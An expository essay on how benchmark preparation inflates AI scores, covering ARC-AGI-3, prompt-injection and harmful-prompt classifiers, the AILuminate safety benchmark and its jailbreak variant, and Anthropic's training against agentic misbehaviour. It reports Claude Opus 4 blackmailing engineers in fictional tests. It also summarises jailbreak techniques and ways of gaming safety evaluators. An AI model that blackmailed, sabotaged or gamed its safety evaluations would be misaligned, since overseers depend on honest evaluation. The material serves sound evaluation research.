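ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses features from the model's developer to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize regards the standard setup as the fairer way to compare companies and the adapted one as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's tools.

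The setup greatly affects scores. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a July experiment that ran GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Neither setting requires new training. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score in the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also made, because the scores come from different setups.

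On the standard setup alone, OpenAI's best score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The scoring formula exaggerates such changes somewhat, since a model that halves its actions can quadruple its score on a level. But the formula can't explain most of the rise from March. The organisers stop a model after five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes is worth at least about 4%, and a score of 0.5% means the model completed very few levels.

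High scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached about 99% with Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program and use it to plan. But the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the same games by replaying human moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which also used only the public games, warns that newer models' training data may include them. The gap between public and semi-private scores doesn't help to detect this, because the public games are easier by design. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

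### General progress or preparation

Scores fell from well over a third on ARC-AGI-2 to almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, which uses a different format. We can't infer from this fall how much preparation had inflated the ARC-AGI-2 scores. If only the format had changed, the fall would suggest that much of the earlier success depended on familiarity, but ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and planning, and it scores efficiency. Its makers also designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI, so they intended scores to be low at the start.

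The later rise may have happened because models became better at reasoning about unfamiliar situations, because developers trained them for this kind of game, or both.

ARC Prize favours general progress as the explanation. It examined recordings of GPT-6 Astra's play and found that the model had invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take next. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels. The examples of notation that ARC Prize published come from public games, but Astra also scored 99.9% on the semi-private games. The designers had made these unlike the public ones, so copying known solutions would not have been enough. Models also improved in areas that don't resemble ARC. According to Faisal, the organisers think the same abilities contributed to the proof of the Riemann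 hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

Developers could still have prepared their models for the format, since working out a game's rules and keeping good notes are skills they can train on similar games. Earlier failures also suggest that some of the skill that models lacked was specific to the format. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a common failure was mistaking a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Sokoban, and wasting actions testing the wrong rules. A model could learn to avoid that by playing many ARC-like games, without becoming better at reasoning elsewhere.

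The best evidence that developers prepared models for the format comes from Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed this model, unlike its earlier ones, after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain on the benchmark. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers had released three preview games in July 2025, and the models of March 2026 still scored under 1%.

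Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The model scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the genre, although the Witness results don't establish what data Anthropic used.

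Greg Kamradt, one of the makers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that the conventional game might not have tested novelty and that the unusual one could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being much weaker overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. That comparison is uncertain because ARC-AGI-3's score squares efficiency, so the same improvement in play could look larger there than on a benchmark with a different scoring rule.

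Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 contest with 72.56%, and an entry by Frieder (2026), described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's program tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though one of the selected submissions used a version improved by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. ARC Prize lists 3.26% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general model from the same autumn. The two systems differ in too many ways to measure how much preparing for the public format contributed, but their scores suggest that a system built for the format can do very well on unseen games without using one of the leading commercial models.

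### Data that would separate them

The most useful comparison would involve a second format that no developer knew about. Researchers would test an older and a newer model on both formats and subtract:

effect of preparation = gain on ARC-AGI-3 − gain on the unannounced format

If scores on both sets of games started at 5%, and a newer model scored 60% on ARC-AGI-3 but 25% on the unannounced games, preparation would account for 35 of the 55 points gained on ARC-AGI-3. This assumes that the two formats are equally difficult, use the same scoring and setup, and benefit equally from general progress. Witness attempts such a comparison with a different design. With 55 games, the Hoeffding margin for a single score is about 18 points, so noise could easily hide a modest effect.

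Developers could provide more direct evidence by disclosing how many ARC-like games they used in training, or by training two otherwise identical models with and without them. Outsiders could try to equalise practice, as in the test-task experiments, by training older open models on many new games in the same format. They could then check whether those models catch up with newer ones on the private games. As with GSM8K, the practice might also teach the older models to reason better, and only a test in an unfamiliar format could show whether it had.

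Each new ARC version offers one chance to make such a test, because a model finished before the format became public can't have been prepared for it, whereas later models may have been. New versions are expensive to create. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% less than six months after the release. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, will again produce scores from models that could not have practised for it. But if its designers keep only tasks that current models fail, those scores will be low whether or not the models' success on ARC-AGI-3 was general. A fairer test would fix the format and select tasks using results from people alone, before any AI model had tried them.

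## Harmful-prompt classifiers: holding out whole data sources

If a model is small enough to retrain many times, researchers can test how it performs on something new by removing one part of its training data, retraining it, and testing it on the missing part. Unlike the ARC organisers, they don't need to create a new test format. Several teams have done this with harmful-prompt classifiers, which companies also call guardrails. These check messages to a language model and flag those that ask for something dangerous or try to override the model's instructions.

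### Training data from many sources

No single collection covers everything a harmful-prompt classifier should catch. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets on language-model safety and found that much of the work had happened in parallel, with very different goals. Some harms are also rare in real data. OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) reports that public examples of certain categories were hard to find. Developers therefore combine data from several sources. For *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), NVIDIA used human annotation, existing public datasets and synthetic examples of rare harms.

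Each dataset has its own typical layout, length and vocabulary, and many contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. A classifier could learn that anything laid out like a business email is harmless, because all the emails in its training data were. It would then do well on new prompts from the same datasets, even if those prompts had been kept secret, but miss a harmful email from another source.

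### Three estimates for one classifier

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters. The study combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The language model Llama 3.1 8B read each prompt, and a simple statistical classifier used the model's internal numbers, called activations, to predict whether the prompt was malicious. Fomin then estimated the classifier's performance in three ways:

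- Cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test.
- Six of the datasets have official test splits, prompts that their makers set aside for testing.
- Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this purpose, which left 17.

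The results are AUC (area under the curve) scores. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Estimate | AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| Official test splits | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| Leave one dataset out | 0.912 | 8.8% |

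The classifier put about 22 times as many pairs in the wrong order on a new dataset as it did in cross-validation. Results on the official test splits did not reveal this increase in errors, even though the classifier had not trained on the prompts in those splits.

Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models. Cross-validation gave all four models an AUC above 0.99, while leaving out whole datasets gave between 0.829 and 0.920. The true gaps may be slightly larger, because Fomin chose the layer to use in each of the three added models by its accuracy on the left-out datasets.

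For the six datasets with official test splits, the differences in accuracy varied widely:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test split | Whole dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
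| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron is a collection of ordinary business emails. The classifier trained without any of them flagged about one in six as malicious. The deepset gap means little because the dataset's official split has only 116 prompts. The two accuracy columns also use different prompts from each dataset, so small differences could come from the choice of prompts.

### Clues that identify a dataset

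Six of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly just by recognising its dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing.

Fomin also looked for features that the harmful-prompt classifier relied on only because of a particular dataset. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight when one of the datasets was left out of training. Other reasonable cut-offs gave counts between 7 and 28.

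This evidence does not prove that dataset clues caused the gap. Deleting the 14 features hardly changed the AUC, apparently because other features made up for them. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and the best raised accuracy on left-out datasets by only 0.7 points. Removing the information that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy, which suggests that the same activations carry information about both source and harm.

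Mosscap was the only dataset devoted to its kind of attack, so leaving it out removed most of that category from the training data. The lower score could therefore reflect an unfamiliar layout, an unfamiliar attack, or both.

### From datasets to categories

The method is older than these classifiers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe a version for choosing between image classifiers. It also works with categories as the groups:

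1. Sort the questions into groups, one for each category.
2. Train a model on all the groups except one.
3. Test it on the group left out.
4. Repeat until every group has been left out once.
5. Average the scores.

The average estimates accuracy in untested categories (A_out), the number that a private test in known categories can't supply for the overstatement formula.

When a dataset is held out, other examples of its category can still be in the training data. Fomin's collection had two datasets of direct harmful requests. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when only the dataset being tested was held out, but 44.6% when both were. For two other groups of attacks, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than holding out one dataset at a time.

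In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) removed four randomly chosen topics from a single dataset all at once. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
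| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The average score fell by about 6 points, which doesn't represent any of the four topics well. Three scores hardly changed, while the copyright score fell by 25 points, perhaps because copyright has less in common with the topics that remained. Testers should therefore report the score for each group as well as the average.

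*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports the largest contrast. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to override its developer's instructions. Akhi's classifier scored 100% on a random split of the data and 75.5% on a test dominated by three types of attack missing from training. Labelling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0% on the second test. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier missed some attacks of the withheld types but caught every attack of the types it had trained on, even with new wording.

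Akhi then added 24 examples of the two main withheld types to the training data. Accuracy on a test containing those types and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. A developer who knows only the names of a test's categories could easily write 24 examples. But the training data contained no harmless prompts in the same forms as the new attacks, and the classifier learned to treat the forms themselves as malicious. For one of the two types, its accuracy on harmless prompts in a similar form fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A test without such prompts would have shown only the improvement.

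Leaving a category out of training can also have almost no effect on how well a detector catches it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector trained with each of four attack families left out in turn. It caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. All four families are attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so they may be much more alike than categories such as fraud and violence.

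### The groups nobody has thought of

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say the method assumes that the known and new groups come from the same "meta-distribution", a source that produces groups as an ordinary source produces questions. Test makers, however, list the harms they know about instead of drawing categories at random from such a source, and the harms missing from the list may be missing because they are unusual.

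Even if the groups were drawn at random, their number would limit the precision of the average accuracy. In Fomin's main experiment, accuracy on a left-out dataset ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. For a fixed model tested on 17 randomly drawn new groups, the Hoeffding margin on the average accuracy would be about 33 points. This margin is cautious, but adding prompts to the existing groups would not reduce it.

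The groups may also be less separate than they look. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones. If a left-out dataset shares prompts or methods with those in training, the test will be too easy. Fomin warns of this and recommends choosing datasets that differ in both attacks and format.

### Models that someone else has trained

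Leave-one-out testing requires control over training, because the tester must train a separate model for each held-out group, 17 in this case. Fomin could train each one in minutes because only the small classifier on top of Llama needed training. Llama itself stayed the same, and its original training text may have included some of the public datasets. To hold out a category such as privacy from a large language model's training, someone would have to remove it from an enormous collection of text and repeat the whole training. An outsider can't do that to the commercial chatbots that safety benchmarks such as AILuminate are meant to grade.

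Outsiders can still test a finished classifier on new sources, but they may not know which sources are new to it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined fifteen released prompt-injection detectors and found only two whose developers had published enough training data to audit. One of them, PIGuard, was trained on many attacks from one half of a benchmark called BIPIA and none from the other half. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the unseen half, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates AI agents using tools. Liu calls the 95.1% "an in-distribution score".

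On a third benchmark, PIGuard did no better on attacks whose text was in its training data in another form, catching 52.1% of them and 55.8% of the rest. In Liu's audit, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks had none of their attacks in its training data, but its developers had trained it on similar-looking inputs. Training on inputs of a similar form mattered more than leaked content, as it did for multiple-choice questions in the test-task experiments.

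The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.01. Their rankings therefore changed with the source of the test, unlike the rankings on the remade image tests, which stayed stable.

### 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. The published comparison covers nine of the models, all of which did worse on the new prompts, by between 6.5 and 57.2 points.

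The two sets had very different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through gets most harmless prompts right, so it scores better on the public set even if it is no better at recognising harm there. The last column below estimates the drop on harmful prompts alone, assuming that each guardrail handled harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

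| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap | Estimated drop on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 |

Nearly all of Llama Guard's gap disappears. Its main problem was catching only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Neither the mixture nor chance explains the gaps of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, which is larger than the smallest gap but far smaller than the largest.

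Those large gaps could have several causes. Young suggests that the developers may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differed in style and difficulty. Many public prompts state a harmful aim outright, while most of the new ones make it less obvious. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to get past guardrails, and ten were borderline cases where the right answer depends on the policy. The two sets were not matched as GSM1k and GSM8k were, so even a guardrail that was never trained on the public prompts could show a large gap.

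Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for the small gap between its scores on public and new prompts. But that model was wrong about half the time on the new prompts and blocked about a third of all harmless prompts. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would look even better by this measure, because it would score about 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one.

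## AILuminate: hidden prompts in twelve published hazard categories

Outsiders who grade commercial chatbots can keep their test prompts secret, but they can't remove a hazard from a model's training data and retrain the model, as researchers did with harmful-prompt classifiers. MLCommons, a nonprofit with academics and AI companies on its board, keeps 12,000 prompts per language hidden for AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often chatbots give harmful answers. The twelve hazard categories the prompts come from are public. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested with the AILuminate family of benchmarks.

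### The hazards and the standard

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0 and its hazards:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice (health, legal, financial, electoral) |

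Contextual hazards are harmful only in some settings, so an organisation can leave them out when they don't apply.

A public assessment standard defines what counts as a violation for each hazard. Under privacy, for example, a chatbot may repeat publicly available facts about a person but may not reveal their login details. Specialised advice is acceptable if the reply warns that it may be unreliable and suggests consulting a professional. The people who label replies do not check whether the advice is correct. A developer who reads this rule could therefore pass most of the category by training a model to add disclaimers, without making its medical advice more accurate.

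### Two prompt sets from one pool

Three companies supplied roughly equal numbers of prompts, spread evenly across the hazard categories and two types of user. Naive users ask directly for something harmful, while knowledgeable users add a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher.

MLCommons drew two sets at random from this pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers use the practice set to find problems, and MLCommons uses the hidden set for the official grade. Ghosh and colleagues write that a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

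A random split makes the practice and hidden sets equally difficult apart from chance, whereas GSM1k matches the difficulty of GSM8k only approximately. If a chatbot gives violating replies to 1% of prompts, the 95% margin for the difference between its violation rates on the two sets is about 0.25 percentage points. A rate of 1% on the practice set and 2% on the hidden set would be strong evidence that the developer had fitted the model to the practice prompts.

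This assumes that the prompts are independent, but suppliers could write several variants of one idea. Related prompts may therefore be in both sets. If so, training on the practice set would also help with the hidden one, and the gap would be smaller.

Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison of scores on the practice and hidden prompts. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the hidden set to check for overfitting. As with GSM1k, neither comparing the scores nor rotating in reserve prompts would reveal general preparation for the tested categories.

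### From replies to grades

A group of language models, called the evaluator, judges whether each reply violates the standard. MLCommons trained some of them on replies to practice prompts, each labelled by three people, with the majority deciding. A model's uncertainty about a reply is its entropy:

*H* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to "violating", and *H* is largest when *p* is one half. MLCommons can adjust how the evaluator treats uncertain cases, and aims to miss few violations even though this means marking many acceptable replies as violations.

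MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses to evaluate responses or how it combines their results. A developer with a copy of the evaluator could build it into a chatbot and block every reply it would mark as a violation, which could give the chatbot a perfect score even if some of its replies were still unsafe.

The score *S* is the percentage of replies that the evaluator marks as violating. Most grades depend on how this compares with a reference score:

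*S*\* = *S* / *S*ref

MLCommons sets the reference score by taking the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and using the worse of their scores. The last column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference score were 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* at most 0.1% | 0–12 |
| Very Good | *S*\* at most 0.5 | 13–120 |
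| Good | *S*\* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121–359 |
| Fair | *S*\* from 1.5 to below 3 | 360–719 |
| Poor | *S*\* of 3 or more | 720 or more |

A chatbot graded Good is thus about as safe on this test as the best small open models. As those models improve, a chatbot needs a lower violation rate to earn the same grade. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of preparation, because some developers may have prepared for the hazards much more than the makers of the reference models did.

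### Rules against tuning to the test

MLCommons discourages techniques that are likely to raise a score without a matching gain in safety. It bars developers from analysing the topics within the hazard categories and tuning a system to refuse questions about them. An advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. MLCommons can check compliance by technical means and by asking developers for periodic declarations, and it can ban offenders permanently.

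The rule on refusals matters because every prompt is designed to elicit a harmful reply. A chatbot that refused to answer anything would produce no violations and could be graded Excellent, much as a guardrail that blocked every prompt would have scored well on Young's new prompts.

Less crude cases are harder to judge. Suppose a developer writes thousands of privacy prompts and trains a model to handle them properly. The score on the hidden prompts would rise whether the model got better at handling privacy prompts in general, which is the improvement MLCommons wants, or only at handling prompts similar in form to the developer's.

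The licence forbids training on the sample prompts. But according to a checklist in Ghosh and colleagues' paper, developers do not sign an agreement to this effect, and MLCommons has not added marker text to make such training detectable. MLCommons refuses to run tests on demand, which limits how often developers can use official scores to tune their models.

### What a good grade supports

A grade of Good supports the claim that, in the evaluator's judgement, the chatbot gives violating replies about as often as the reference models when people without expert attack skills send single requests about the twelve hazards. The claim covers requests like those the three suppliers wrote, in the language of the test. With 12,000 randomly drawn prompts, sampling error should be small, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that evaluator errors can leave a result spanning several grades.

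They also list much that the grade does not cover:

- Hazards outside the list, such as bias, inaccurate medical advice and environmental impact.
- Expert attackers who adapt their methods to a specific model. Ghosh and colleagues expect them to obtain a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies.
- Conversations with more than one exchange. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared attacks in single messages and longer conversations on 15 models, and for eight of them the success rates differed by more than 15 points.
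- Real users' requests. Contractors wrote the prompts, and the English version follows US cultural norms.

Ghosh and colleagues state that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety". If the twelve hazard categories covered 60% of the harmful requests a chatbot received, and its violation rate was 1% on those and 10% on the rest, its overall rate would be 4.6%, but its test result would be about 1%.

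A model can also have a low rate of unsafe responses because it misunderstands the requests. In a pilot study of models that read images, some open models seemed "safe by accident" for this reason, and they might become more dangerous as they get better at understanding images.

The grade for an individual hazard can also reflect other kinds of harm, because the scoring assigns each violation to the category of the prompt. If a chatbot answered a prompt about defamation by explaining how to commit fraud, its defamation grade would fall.

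### Why publish the hazards

Ghosh and colleagues want the benchmark to help developers find weaknesses and help others decide whether to buy or permit a system. Both purposes require public categories. A school choosing a chatbot needs to know that the test covered self-harm, and a clinic needs to know that the test did not check the accuracy of medical advice.

Developers should also prepare for many of these hazards. Training that stops a chatbot from revealing home addresses protects the people who live there, even if the developer did it to get a better grade.

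However, a published list also shows developers which hazards will not affect their grade, so a company with limited time might work on privacy and ignore bias. Keeping the list secret would remove that incentive, but developers would not know which problems to fix. It makes more sense to publish the hazards and test separately for unlisted ones.

### The same hazards under attack

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety measures. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a draft benchmark, version 0.5, that applies jailbreaks to the same twelve hazards. It has three steps:

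1. Give each system ordinary harmful requests and record its safety score, the percentage of replies that do not violate the standard.
2. Use attack techniques such as role-playing, misdirection and encoding to elicit harmful replies.
3. Subtract the second safety score from the first. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap.

The first release covered 39 text-only systems. Their safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under attack. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports the changes in grade:

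| Change under attack | Systems |
|---|---|
| No lower grade | 4 |
| One grade lower | 29 |
| Two grades lower | 6 |

Five of the six larger falls were from Good to Poor, and the other was from Very Good to Fair. No system scored above Good under attack. The grades are broad, so a loss of about 20 points usually lowered a system by only one grade. Good covered violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, and Fair extended to 46.3%.

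The evaluator adds considerable uncertainty. MLCommons gives it a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%, and says these rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. If the evaluator had wrongly flagged 29.7% of all acceptable replies, every system would have had a violation rate of about 30% or more, but three were below 7.7% on ordinary requests. The published error rates must therefore refer to a different mixture of replies or use a different definition. Using the same evaluator before and after the attack makes the comparison fairer, but it may make different errors on the two sets of replies.

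The results show that a good grade for a hazard is weak evidence of how a system will handle more skilful requests for the same harmful material. The gap between results on ordinary requests and under attack doesn't measure overfitting to AILuminate, because the attacks were meant to be harder, and even a system with no preparation for the benchmark would probably do worse on them. The ordinary requests were also MLCommons' 1,200 public demonstration prompts, not the hidden set, so some systems may have trained on them.

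An attacker who adapts to a particular model can succeed even more often. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by PRISM Eval in which an automated tool raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. Techniques that worked on one model were often less effective on others, so a fixed set of attacks would miss some of each model's weaknesses.

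### What companies fixed after a face-analysis audit

An older series of audits provides evidence on how companies respond to a named weakness. The audits tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on pictures of politicians from several countries. Their audit, Gender Shades, reported results by gender and skin type. WGBH News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) reported that the products were about 99% accurate for light-skinned men but made far more errors for darker-skinned women.

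Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | In the first audit | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |

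All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not reduce overall accuracy. In 2018, the overall error rates were 6.6% for Kairos and 8.7% for Amazon.

Public criticism is a plausible reason for the improvement, since the first three companies improved most in the group with the worst results. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. They could also read about the weakness once the first audit was public. If criticism explains the difference, being named may have mattered more than knowing the category.

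The audits do not isolate the effect of knowing the category, because the second one reused the pictures from the first. The auditors had not given the companies the picture set, but their paper contained enough information to reconstruct it. The companies may have improved by training on more varied faces, by fitting their software to the politicians in the pictures, or both. Testing new pictures of people from the same groups would help separate these explanations.

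Even a real improvement in guessing gender might not carry over to other tasks. In 2019, NIST, the US standards agency, studied 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. NIST didn't compare the three companies' products from before and after the first audit, so its results can't show whether their improvements carried over.

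### Safety training for one known evaluation

A more direct test would be to train a model for one safety evaluation and then use a different evaluation to check whether it had become safer elsewhere. Anthropic has published such an experiment, which began with a failure of its ordinary safety training. Most of that training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations, without the tools that let a model act on its own. This had been sufficient for chatbots, but the models sometimes misbehaved in fictional workplaces where they could use tools. For example, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of trials. A good grade on a benchmark of chat prompts would have been a poor guide to this behaviour.

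Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used three of these scenarios as their main evaluation: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar situations, in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour. They also tried training on quite different examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Amounts of text are in tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text.

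| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

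Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". The advice training improved results on the separate assessment too, where that model did better than those trained on either amount of similar scenarios.

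The improvement depended on the quality of the advice in the training examples as well as their subject. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, misbehaviour in the main evaluation rose to 19%.

The released models offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the evaluation, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

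This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and the separate assessment was an older version of Anthropic's own assessment. The researchers also tried many sets of training data and compared them on the main evaluation, so the best results there may be slightly inflated. That selection can't easily explain why the two kinds of training had different effects on the separate assessment. Both reduced misbehaviour in the main evaluation to about 1%, and only the separate assessment showed which model had improved more generally.

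## School exams: secret questions on a published syllabus

Education researchers have long checked one test against another, as Anthropic did with its safety training. Test makers keep school exam questions secret until exam day, but teachers know the syllabus, the formats and, from past papers, the kinds of question that come up most years. Many teachers also have strong reasons to want high scores, because US states have rewarded and penalised schools for their results.

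Score inflation is the part of a rise in scores that doesn't reflect a rise in what people take the scores to measure. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007) identifies it where gains on a "high-stakes" exam, one with consequences for schools or pupils, outpace gains on a low-stakes test. In 1951, more than 20 years before Goodhart's law, the test designer E. F. Lindquist warned that whatever a widely used test measures "tends in itself to become the real objective of instruction".

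### Teaching, reallocation and coaching

Teachers can raise scores by giving the subject more time, working harder or finding more effective methods, and their pupils then know more.

They can also move time from topics the exam seldom covers to topics it covers often. Koretz (2015) calls this reallocation in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*. It can be an improvement if the neglected topics don't matter much, but it inflates scores if readers take the score to cover those topics. For example, dropping geometry may inflate a mathematics score, but cutting art lessons to make room for mathematics doesn't.

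Coaching, in Koretz's sense, is practice on incidental features of an exam, such as its layout, its marking rules or the numbers it tends to use. One preparation book for the Massachusetts exams advised pupils to memorise common sets of whole-number side lengths for right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who has memorised them can answer some questions on Pythagoras' theorem without knowing how to use it.

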